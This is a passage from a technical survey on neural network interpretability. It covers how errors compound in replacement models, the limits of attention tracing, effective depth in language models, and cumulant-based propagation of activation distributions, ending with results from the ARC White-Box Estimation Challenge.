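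Small errors in each replacement can compound to produce that figure. The small model has 17 MLPs. If each replacement independently had a 4% chance of changing the predicted token, all 17 together would leave it unchanged about 50% of the time (0.96¹⁷). In a model with 80 layers, the same error rate would leave about 4% of predictions unchanged (0.96⁸⁰). Real errors are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration and can't be used as an estimate for any larger model.

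Errors inside the network build up much as they did with straight segments, because the residual stream carries each error forward and it affects what later layers compute. If every layer adds an error of size 1 and these errors are independent, the total grows like the square root of the number of layers. If they all point in the same direction, the total equals the earlier layer-by-layer bound, with a gain of 1 if later layers leave the existing error unchanged and 1.1 if each layer enlarges it by 10%.

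| Layers replaced | Independent errors, no reaction | Aligned errors, no reaction | Aligned errors, 10% reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4.1 | 17 | 41 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 80 | about 20,500 |

In a real transformer, normalisation limits this growth by dividing by the size of the stream. The corrected replacement model lacks this limit because its denominators are frozen. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over further layers, the replacement model's effects gradually became less accurate in direction, and their size could be catastrophically wrong. They suspect that the frozen denominators cause these errors.

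The error terms cannot fix this. They correct for the transcoder's error on the original prompt, but they stay constant when someone changes a feature, even though the true error would change. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a related method that also relies on error terms. The circuits the method's developers interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, and removing the error terms severely disrupted the model.

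*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures reconstruction and replacement separately. Reconstruction is how closely a transcoder's output matches that of the MLP it replaces, and replacement is how closely the whole substituted model's predictions match the original's. The transcoders had middling reconstruction errors, but models using them made predictions substantially further from the original's than any version built from the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders better than neurons on their own measures, but their baseline zeroed every neuron below a threshold. The newer result suggests that a fairer choice of neurons can outperform transcoders on the test that matters most for depth, which is whether the replacements still work when stacked.

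Cross-layer transcoders reduce the number of steps over which errors can build up, but only by rearranging the computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary transcoders, which each imitate a single layer, contained a path of seven successive "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. This graph is easier to read but hides a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the shorter graph is unfaithful to it.

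### Why attention went where it did

If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model that continues with "Sally" has to find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the word after it. When Ameisen and colleagues traced this in Haiku, the graph showed "Sally" features promoting the output "Sally". It did not show the matching "Aunt", because the match affects only the attention weights, which the researchers had frozen.

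The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option, but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. A frozen formula shows which tokens supplied the information on this prompt, but not why the model attended to them or which tokens it would attend to if the options were in a different order.

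Explaining the attention weights requires explaining the attention scores, and each score is a product of what two positions contain. With about 100 active features at each position, a single score involves about 10,000 pairs of features, and each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) computes a separate score for every pair of positions. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to decompose attention as well. Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform for such tools, has since added graphs that trace attention.

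Another approach is to simplify the model's attention before explaining it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 so that most attention connections had no effect. Accounting for 90% of the attribution in ten graphs then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than in the original model. This makes the paths much easier to list, but they are the retrained model's paths, and the original may have worked differently.

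### Are the layers almost linear anyway?

If each layer were nearly linear, freezing it would lose little. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) compared the embeddings at successive layers of models including GPT and LLaMA. A linear map turned one layer's embeddings into the next's almost perfectly, with a similarity score of 0.99. Removing some of the most linear blocks, or replacing them with linear maps, did not significantly affect performance.

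Most of that score may come from the residual connection. Suppose a layer adds a vector that is one-tenth as long as its input, at right angles to it, and has no linear relation to it. Copying the input would still capture 1/1.01, or about 99%, of the output's squared length. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that linearity falls when they remove the residual part, and they attribute the drop to the small size of the layers' outputs.

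Small nonlinear additions also accumulate. If 80 layers each add 1% to the squared length in a new direction, the original signal makes up 1/1.01⁸⁰, or 45%, of the final squared length. A network can therefore be strongly nonlinear even when each step from one layer to the next is nearly linear. This is consistent with Balogh's finding that linear replacements did little harm individually but great harm together.

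### Do language models use their depth?

If each layer changes the stream only slightly, the extra layers might add little. Csordás and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B with school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly affected what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them and almost none on the processing of future tokens. Late layers still mattered about as much as early ones for the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues also applied the model's final output step to the stream at intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, and found that the predictions began to converge on the final answer around halfway through the model. The second half seems mostly to refine the current prediction,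 with each layer working largely independently.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the model used more layers for harder problems. They gave it questions that required different numbers of steps, and mathematics problems at different levels of difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. The average depth of the layers' influence stayed about the same, which suggests that the model doesn't handle longer chains of reasoning by extending them into later layers. This doesn't contradict the two-step path from Dallas to Austin, which could fit within the first half of a model.

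Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up each model, matched best. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. The pattern is suggestive, but it shows only which layers match best, so the larger model could still compute things that the smaller one doesn't.

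*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirmed that models in the Qwen 2.5 family underuse their depth across model sizes, levels of task difficulty and training methods, including training to reason at length. The paper offers no remedy and calls for better-validated measures of how much depth a model uses.

The underuse may not be inherent to transformers. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics alone, and these models used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the models were not also trained to predict the questions. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly failed to produce the same change.

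The difference between the first and second halves of a model could matter more for explaining it than the total number of layers. Where late layers barely depend on one another, we can describe each one separately, and an error in one description is unlikely to spread to the others. The first half is harder to explain because its layers build on each other's results.

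## How can the distribution of activations be followed from layer to layer?

A linear formula describes what a network does at or near one input. To describe its behaviour over a population of inputs, we can work out the distribution of activations in each layer from the distribution in the layer before it, until we reach the output. Beyond one hidden layer, this requires approximations. In wide random networks with a few hidden layers, the best approximations are far more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation.

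### Random weights or random inputs

An older theory averages over random weights instead of random inputs. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that as a random network with one hidden layer gets wider, its outputs at any fixed set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. Several groups extended this to deep networks around 2018. The function κ(ρ), which gave the share of a deep random network that a single line can capture, belongs to this theory.

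Random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so each output averages to zero over all possible weights, whatever the input. But applying κ four times shows that in a random network with four hidden layers, a constant that doesn't depend on the input typically makes up about 68% of an output's average squared size. The theory gives the constant's typical size. Finding its value and sign, which vary between networks, requires the weights.

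Statistical physicists call an average over the weights "annealed" and an average for one given set of weights "quenched". Wu and colleagues estimate the quenched average, which is the one needed to explain a given network. Labatie (2018), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, first held the weights fixed and described how activations spread over the data, then treated the weights as random.

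### Three neurons by hand

Suppose the inputs to a layer have means μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds each input's variance, and the other entries measure how pairs of inputs vary together. With weight matrix W and biases b, the pre-activations have

means Wμ + b and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ.

These formulas are exact for any distribution. The approximation comes at the activation function, where the method treats the pre-activations as Gaussian. A ReLU neuron's average output M is then μΦ(α) + σφ(α), as in the tent example, where μ and σ are the pre-activation's mean and standard deviation and α = μ/σ. The variance of the output is

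V = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α) − M².

Take two independent standard Gaussian inputs and two neurons with pre-activations

z₁ = x₁

z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 1.

Both pre-activations have variance 1. Their means are 0 and 1, and their covariance is 0.6 because they share x₁. After ReLU, the outputs h₁ and h₂ have means 0.399 and 1.083 and variances 0.341 and 0.751.

The covariance of h₁ and h₂ takes more work. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived it as a series. If ρ is the correlation between the two pre-activations, the k-th term is

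(ρᵏ/k!) × (σ₁ᵏ × k-th derivative of M₁) × (σ₂ᵏ × k-th derivative of M₂),

where the derivatives measure how each neuron's average output responds to its own μ. For ReLU, the first derivative is Φ(α), the probability that the neuron is on. In the example, the first term is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.841 = 0.252. The second adds 0.017, and all the others together change the total by less than 0.0001, so the covariance is 0.270.

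A third neuron takes both outputs and computes ReLU(h₂ − h₁). Its pre-activation has mean 1.083 − 0.399 = 0.684 and variance 0.751 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.270 = 0.552. Treating this pre-activation as Gaussian gives an average output of 0.756. Numerical integration gives a true value of 0.726, so the estimate is 4% too high. Leaving out the covariance between h₁ and h₂ nearly doubles the variance to 1.092 and raises the estimate to 0.845, which is 16% too high.

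### From separate neurons to exact covariances

The formulas for M and V come from Frey and Hinton's *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* (1998; journal version 1999). They used the formulas to train networks that generate images from hidden causes, not to explain networks. Training required inferring the hidden values behind each image. They approximated those values with one independent Gaussian per unit, so they needed only the mean and variance of each unit's output and no covariances.

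Later methods that carried covariances had to approximate them. One formula from 2018 was exact for ReLU, but only when every pre-activation had mean zero. The series of Wright and colleagues works for any mean and covers ReLU, GELU and the step function, but it has infinitely many terms and must be truncated in practice. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) replaced the series with closed formulas. It also covered residual connections, which require the covariance between a layer's input and its output. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) already uses its GELU formula instead of a truncated series. None of these methods covers softmax, so they can't follow the distribution through the attention layers of language models.

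Leaving out covariances can make an estimate arbitrarily bad. Kuang and Lin give the example of a layer that copies a standard Gaussian input m times, followed by an output that averages the copies. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1, but a method that treats the copies as independent gives a variance of 1/m.

A common alternative combines the two kinds of analysis by replacing the network with its local linear formula at the average input and passing the Gaussian through that formula. Kuang and Lin compared this with their own method on networks drawn from 36 random designs, all with more than one hidden layer. They measured error by KL divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions. For widely spread inputs, the linear method's median error was about 340 times theirs. Another method, which runs a few carefully chosen inputs through the network, had a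 median error about 33 times theirs.

Their method also beat the linear shortcut for tightly clustered inputs, where a linear formula should work best. The shortcut leaves out the shift in the average caused by curvature. For smooth activation functions, Kuang and Lin proved that once the spread of the inputs is small enough, halving it divides their method's error by about 16, while the linear shortcut's error typically falls only by a factor of 4. The result doesn't cover ReLU, which has a sharp bend.

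Kuang and Lin also criticise earlier tests of these methods, which often trained a network using an approximate distribution and then checked how well it predicted. Training can compensate for a wrong formula, and Frey and Hinton had noted that learning can succeed even when hidden states are computed incorrectly. Kuang and Lin therefore trained their networks by sampling and then compared the distributions. The series became more accurate as the number of terms increased from one to five, and the exact formulas were more accurate still.

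For networks with one hidden layer, the exact formulas give the right mean and covariance of the output, but they can fail at the next layer, where the Gaussian assumption is no longer true. Suppose a hidden neuron outputs 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so its output has mean 1 and variance 1. The next neuron outputs a large number A when it receives more than 3, and 0 otherwise. It never receives more than 3, so its true average output is 0. But a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, so the estimated average is 0.023A.

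### Beyond the bell curve

In a wide layer, pre-activations are usually much closer to Gaussian than in these small examples. Cumulants from the third onwards describe the remaining difference, since they are all zero for a Gaussian. For a single variable x with mean m, the third cumulant is the average of (x − m)³, which measures skew. The fourth is the average of (x − m)⁴ minus three times the squared variance, which measures how heavy the tails are. Joint cumulants extend these measures to pairs, triples and larger groups of neurons.

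Cumulants of independent contributions add, and multiplying a variable by w multiplies its r-th cumulant by wʳ. Suppose a neuron sums n independent inputs with weights of 1/√n or −1/√n. The variance stays the same size, because n × 1/n = 1. The fourth cumulant shrinks by a factor of n, because n × 1/n² = 1/n. The third also shrinks by a factor of about n, because its contributions have random signs and partly cancel. At width 256, the departures from a Gaussian are therefore small, and an algorithm can track the largest of them and ignore the rest.

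The algorithm of Wu and colleagues tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. With K = 2 it is close to the Gaussian method above, and K = 3 adds a third cumulant, κ(i, j, k), for every triple of neurons. Applying the weight matrix is again the easy step. The third cumulant of three new pre-activations is the sum of all the κ(i, j, k), each multiplied by three weights, one for each neuron in the triple.

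For the activation function, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of special polynomials: 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian. For ReLU, the expansion begins

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

The first two terms give the best straight line, which accounts for 73% of the variance of the output. Adding the third term raises this to 97%. Stopping the expansion at any degree gives the best polynomial of that degree for Gaussian inputs. The algorithm computes a separate expansion for each neuron from that neuron's mean and variance.

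The expansion also shows how much a departure from the Gaussian matters. For a ReLU neuron, a small third cumulant κ₃ changes the average output by about

−αφ(α)/σ² × κ₃/6.

In the three-neuron example, the last pre-activation has a third cumulant of 0.162, so the correction is −0.435 × 0.162/6, or −0.012.

| What the estimate uses | Average output of the third neuron | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.845 | 16.4% |
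| Covariances as well | 0.756 | 4.2% |
| Third cumulant as well | 0.745 | 2.5% |
| Exact answer | 0.726 | |

Including the third cumulant helps only modestly because a sum of two terms is still far from Gaussian. In a wide network, the remaining cumulants are much smaller and each extra order helps more.

### When the same neuron appears twice

The full formula for cumulants after an activation function has infinitely many terms. Truncating it works well when all the neurons in a cumulant are different, but badly when one of them appears more than once.

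The covariance series shows why. In a random network of width n, two different pre-activations typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, which is 1/16 at width 256. If both have mean 0 and variance 1, the first term of the series is then 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003, so dropping every term after the first changes the covariance by only about 2%. This error shrinks as the network gets wider.

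The variance of a neuron's output is its covariance with itself, and a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1. The same series is then

0.250 + 0.080 + 0.007 + 0.002 + …,

which adds up to 0.341. Keeping only the first term loses 27% of the variance, and no increase in width reduces that loss. The next layer then starts from the wrong variance.

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem with what they call power cumulants, which treat a power of an activation as a new variable. For example, the variance of h is the average of h² minus the squared average of h, and both averages have exact formulas under a Gaussian. A third cumulant that contains h₁ twice becomes

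κ(h₁, h₁, h₂) = κ(h₁², h₂) − 2κ(h₁)κ(h₁, h₂).

Every cumulant on the right contains each neuron at most once, so the shortened series works again.

Odd values of K need another correction, because cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times shrink more slowly with width than others of the same order. With K = 1, the algorithm would otherwise track only averages, but variances don't shrink with width at all, so it also tracks the layer's average variance as a single extra number. With K = 3, the extra number comes from the fourth cumulants in which neurons appear in pairs.

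Wu and colleagues tested whether these corrections were necessary by removing them. The error then stopped falling as the width n increased, when it should have fallen as 1/nᴷ, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. This holds for each correction separately, because only the extra number matters at K = 1 and only the power cumulants matter at even K. ARC had introduced the general idea of cumulant propagation in 2022, and says the later goal of beating sampling led it to these details.

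### A shorter way to store the triples

At width 256, a table with one entry for every ordered triple of neurons has about 17 million entries. The number of operations needed to pass it through a weight matrix grows as n⁴, where n is the width. For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues reduce this number by never writing out the table.

They store it as a sum of products instead. Each product combines three lists of n numbers, a, b and c, and contributes aᵢbⱼcₖ to the entry for neurons i, j and k, averaged over the possible orders of the three neurons. The algorithm passes a product through the weight matrix by multiplying each of the three lists by that matrix. This gives the same result as before, but the number of operations grows as n³ instead of n⁴.

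Each layer adds 6n new products, so the collection grows with depth. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, the factorised version at width 256 and K = 3 needs about 3.3 billion operations for two hidden layers, compared with 28 billion for the basic version. For four hidden layers, the counts are about 11 billion and 57 billion, so the saving falls from a factor of 8.6 to 5.3.

### A factor of n

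Sampling reaches a mean squared error of ε² with about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² operations, so the total is n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the factorised algorithm can reach the same error in about n/ε² operations, which is faster by a factor of the width. The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of hidden layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard Gaussians.
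- The activation functions are polynomials.
- The squared error ε² is no larger than about 1/n², and shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n.

The error is also an average over random draws of the weights, so it could be larger for a particular draw. When the error is larger than the last condition allows, the basic algorithm only matches sampling, up to a constant factor.

The speedup over sampling comes from how the algorithm's error and number of operations depend on K. With K = 3, the algorithm takes about n³ operations and has a squared error of about 1/n³. Sampling would need n³ runs, or n⁵ operations in all, to match that error, so the speedup is n². But K must be a whole number. If the target error is slightly below 1/n³, the algorithm has to use K = 4, which takes n times as many operations, while sampling needs only slightly more runs. The speedup is then only about n, and the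 theorem has to cover such cases too.

ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't apply to the networks that Wu and colleagues mainly tested. They believe the proof extends to general activation functions, and their measurements support this. In ReLU networks with four hidden layers, the error fell as about 1/nᴷ once the width was large. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse.

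### How well it works at width 256

A theorem about growing width doesn't guarantee anything at a particular width, so Wu and colleagues ran the algorithm on random ReLU networks and compared it with sampling. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion inputs. They used five sets of random weights and values of K from 1 to 4.

With two hidden layers, the factorised versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was usually between 10 and 100, and it shrinks further in deeper networks. GELU and tanh networks gave similar results. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

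These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not time. They assume software that efficiently handles tables with many repeated entries, and Wu and colleagues haven't written that software. On real hardware, their current code still beats sampling for two hidden layers, but ARC says it is often slower than sampling overall. The operation counts are a fair measure of what the mathematics can achieve, but the existing program is unlikely to run a thousand times faster than sampling.

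### Events that sampling never sees

The algorithm has an even larger advantage for rare events. Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3.

For about the same number of operations as the algorithm with K = 3, sampling can run 5,695 inputs. If the true probability is a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695, sampling finds no event in 99% of attempts and estimates zero. In the other 1%, it usually finds one event and gives an estimate a hundred times too high. Its root-mean-square error is about ten times the probability itself, so guessing zero would be more accurate. At such probabilities, the algorithm's relative error was below 30%. It remained more accurate than every alternative until the probability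 was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

Skew affects rare events much more than averages. For a pre-activation with variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.05, skew changes the average ReLU output by about 0.2% when the mean is 1, but raises the estimated probability that the pre-activation exceeds 3 by about 22% when the mean is 0.

The comparison with other methods supports this explanation. One alternative used sampling to estimate the mean and variance of the last pre-activation, then calculated the probability from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Another also used sampling to estimate the third cumulant, and its error was smaller. The full algorithm's error was smaller still, so it must have calculated the cumulants more accurately than sampling could. ARC is interested in rare events because a very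 harmful behaviour may be so rare that it never occurs during ordinary training.

### Knowing every distribution but not where any input goes

Even a method that tracked the distribution perfectly would leave out something important. If the inputs to the sawtooth network are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the outputs of every tent map are too, so the distribution is exactly the same at every depth.

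But it also exactly describes a network that copies its input at every layer. For an input of 0.3, the copying network outputs 0.3 and the ten-layer sawtooth outputs 0.8. For an input of 0.301, they output 0.301 and 0.224. We can tell from the distributions that 10% of outputs exceed 0.9 in both networks, but not which inputs produce them.

Telling the networks apart requires joint information about inputs and outputs. The simplest kind is the covariance between them. Kuang and Lin can calculate an approximate version by carrying a copy of the input alongside each layer. Wu and colleagues use a similar idea to compare two networks. They feed both the same random input, treat the pair as one larger network, and estimate the average squared difference between the outputs A and B from

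(mean of A − mean of B)² + variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

The average squared difference between two copying networks is 0. For a copying network and a sawtooth, the means are equal, each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 0, so the average squared difference is 1/6. The covariance therefore distinguishes the two networks even though their output distributions are identical.

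The sawtooth is symmetric around ½, so its covariance with the input is zero at every depth and can't show what the function does. A higher-order measure, the correlation between the output and (x − ½)², is −0.97 after one layer and −0.24 after two. Each further layer divides it by four, so after ten layers it is about −0.000004. A polynomial needs a degree of at least 1,024 to turn as often as the ten-layer sawtooth, so tracking a few low-order joint cumulants won't recover the function.

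Another option is to divide the inputs into groups and follow each group's distribution separately. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) does this for classification, with a separate distribution for each class. For handwritten digits, it finds that performance depends largely on how the layers transform means and covariances. A few groups can be enough when the goal is to classify inputs.

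Answering a more detailed question takes more groups. To find which inputs the ten-layer sawtooth sends above ½, we have to divide the interval at 1,024 points, because the graph crosses ½ once in each linear piece. If each group lies within a single piece, one linear formula gives the output for every input in the group. The groups then contain all the joint information, but we need as many groups as there are linear regions.

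## Why do distribution methods lose accuracy as layers are added?

At width 256, the cumulant algorithm of Wu and colleagues easily beats sampling in networks with two or four hidden layers. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracks fourth-order cumulants does worse than sampling with the same number of operations. The calculation for each layer is accurate on its own, but it starts from the previous layer's estimate, which already contains errors.

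### Depth divided by width

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm's squared error, divided by the variance of a single run, is at most

c_K · (L/n)ᴷ,

where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width, K the highest order of cumulant tracked, and c_K a constant that depends only on K. They have a heuristic argument for this but no proof. In their tests at width 256, with up to 12 hidden layers, the error roughly followed Lᴷ once L was large.

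At width 256, L/n is 1/64 for 4 layers, 1/32 for 8 and 1/8 for 32. Going from 4 layers to 32 therefore multiplies the bound by 8ᴷ, which is 64 for K = 2, 512 for K = 3 and 4,096 for K = 4. Sampling with N runs, however, gives an error of 1/N on this scale at any depth.

A fair comparison also counts operations. With K = 2, the algorithm costs about as much as n runs, so its error is about L²/n times that of equally expensive sampling. With K of 3 or more, the factorised version stores more products at every layer and costs about as much as L·nᴷ⁻² runs, which makes the ratio about Lᴷ⁺¹/n². If we set all the unknown constants to 1, the ratios are:

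| Network | L/n | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 256 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 1/64 |
| 8 layers, width 256 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| 32 layers, width 256 | 1/8 | 4 | 16 | 512 |
| 16 layers, width 1,024 | 1/64 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1 |

The real constants are not 1, so only the pattern is meaningful. The pattern fits the result at eight layers, where K = 4 was the first version to fall behind sampling. It also shows that extra width helps, but a network with 32 layers and width 256 suits this method poorly.

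Raising K can even increase the error. Each additional order multiplies the bound by L/n and by c_{K+1}/c_K, the growth in the constant, so the bound falls only if the constant grows by a factor of less than n/L. That limit is 64 for 4 layers at width 256, 8 for 32 layers at the same width, and 2 for 8 layers at width 16. This fits the poor results Wu and colleagues got in narrow networks, especially deep ones.

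Their theorem keeps the number of layers fixed while the width grows. If depth grows in proportion to width, L/n stays the same and the conjectured bound doesn't shrink. For example, a network with 128 layers of 1,024 neurons gets no better a bound than one with 32 layers of 256. Nobody knows whether a method without sampling can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. Wu and colleagues believe someone can develop such a method whose error does not increase with depth.

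### A contest at 32 layers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the problem into a public contest in 2026. It explained in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and that its researchers were very confident others could improve them. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but the organisers strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

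According to AIcrowd, which ran the contest, a program receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must return the average activation of every neuron over standard Gaussian inputs. Only the last layer's averages count towards the ranking. The reference answers come from a very large sample, and a software library counts the program's operations.

The warm-up round of the White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a move to 32 layers of the same width, with a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network. One run of such a network takes about 4.2 million operations, so the budget allows roughly 65,000 runs.

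trim_qewas (2026), in *The Compendium*, gives the Phase 1 scoring rule. The score is the squared error in the last layer times the share of the budget used, and shares below 10% count as 10%. Lower is better. For plain sampling above that floor, the number of runs makes no difference, because halving the runs doubles the error and halves the share. The score therefore rewards accuracy per operation.

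In AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the organisers wrote that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". Squared errors from here on are in millionths, for activations whose typical size is about 1. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published methods by a participant who had help from a language model, lists an error of about 0.65 for plain sampling with the whole budget. One of the best documented samplers, by a group called Team Puffi, reached 0.19 with about half the budget.

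That sampler relies on the network having no biases. Without them, doubling the input doubles the output, so a formula can account for the input's length exactly and only its direction needs sampling. Team Puffi ran the network on 66,048 directions spread very evenly over the sphere, rather than on random ones.

The organisers chose 16 layers of 1,024 neurons for Phase 2, saying they wanted to make cumulant methods more competitive, though they still expected depth to be a challenge. This returned the ratio of depth to width, L/n, to 1/64, the same as for four layers of 256 neurons. The larger budget again allowed about 65,000 runs.

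The change seems to have worked. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order cumulant method that ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard, with a squared error of 0.021 × 10⁻⁶ using a quarter of the budget. We can estimate the error of plain sampling with the same amount of computation, which allows about 16,500 runs. In a wide random network, the part of a sixteenth-layer activation that varies with the input has an average variance of about 0.07. Dividing this by 16,500 gives a squared error of about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 200 times that of the cumulant method.

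The positions and errors given here come from public leaderboards and write-ups. The prize rankings depend on a private re-run with new networks, and participants expected the winners to be announced on 15 November 2026.

### Thirty-five network shapes

In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) studied why the second-order method (K = 2) failed in Phase 1. Henry also compared the method with sampling across 35 combinations of width and depth, and posted the results in the discussion under another participant's write-up, *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*. Each entry below is the method's median squared error divided by that of sampling with the same number of operations, so a value less than 1 means propagation had the lower error.

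| Layers | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 2.68 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

For K = 2, the conjecture predicts a ratio equal to a constant times L²/n, and the wide networks follow this closely with a constant of 0.35. At width 1,024, the formula gives 0.09, 0.35 and 0.79 for 16, 32 and 48 layers, and the measured values are 0.12, 0.34 and 0.78. The formula fails in the narrowest and deepest networks, where the measured ratio levels off or falls. For 48 layers of width 64, the formula gives 12.6, but the measured ratio is 2.42.

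The Phase 1 networks are almost exactly at the crossover, with a ratio of 1.04 and an uncertainty range of 0.75 to 1.38, which includes a tie. The table compares the methods at equal compute, whereas sampling clearly won the contest because it could use more. At width 256, the second-order method uses only as much compute as 512 runs and cannot make use of any more, while a sampler can continue to 65,000 runs.

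Much of the change with depth comes from sampling getting easier. A deep random network gives nearly the same output for every input, and the variance that sampling has to average away shrinks roughly as 1/L², where L is the number of layers. At width 256, Henry measured the second-order method's squared error as 73, 74 and 74 millionths at 24, 32 and 48 layers. This nearly constant absolute error is consistent with an error relative to the variance of (L/n)², where n is the width.

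Third-order propagation should do better, but only up to some depth. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the participant hyojun_kwon found that its gain fell from 46-fold with 4 layers to 1.3-fold with 32, where it was also unstable. Each time the depth doubled, the error grew by a larger factor, first 3.1, then 7.9 and then 11.8. Under the conjecture, the relative error for K = 3 should grow about 8-fold with each doubling, so the increase from 16 to 32 layers was larger than expected. Fourth-order propagation ran out of memory at 16 layers on a machine with 61.5 gigabytes, and at 32 layers on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

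The size of the third-order gain at 32 layers is uncertain. The survey doesn't give kwon's baseline, and also reports that full third-order propagation only matched a simple correction to the second-order method, which cut the error about threefold. In both findings, most of the advantage seen at four layers had disappeared.

### An accurate step repeated 32 times

The second-order method fails in deep networks because the estimates of mean and covariance that reach the last layer are inaccurate. Henry had expected the cause to be activations becoming less Gaussian with depth, and tested this by giving the last layer the true mean and covariance of its inputs. The squared error of that single step was 1.16 millionths, compared with 60 millionths when the method worked through all 32 layers itself. The Gaussian approximation therefore remains good at layer 32.

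Henry then ran the whole chain while replacing one quantity with its true value at every layer:

| Quantity set to its true value | Final squared error, in millionths |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Means | 1.64 |
| Variances | 180 |
| Whole covariance matrix | 100 |

True means remove nearly all the error. To see why errors in the means last so long, suppose the estimated means entering a layer are slightly wrong. Random weights with variance 2/n double the average squared error. Each neuron then multiplies its own error by the slope of its average output, which for ReLU is the probability p that the neuron is on. The layer as a whole therefore multiplies the average squared error by

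2 × (average of p²).

Each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by twice the average of p², where p is the fraction of inputs for which a neuron is on. If every neuron is on for half the inputs, the multiplier is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, so each layer removes half of the squared error. If half the neurons are always on and the others always off, the multiplier is 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the layer removes none of it. Random ReLU networks move from the first case towards the second as depth grows. According to the theory of wide networks, the multiplier rises from 0.5 in the first layer to 0.84 in the eleventh and 0.93 in the thirty-second.

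Old errors therefore fade more and more slowly while every layer adds a new one. Hyojun_kwon described this as a feedback loop with a gain of about 1. trim_qewas observed the accumulation by supplying the true means and covariances once, at different depths. Doing this after the first layer did not improve the final score, but doing it after layer 24 improved it 3.7-fold.

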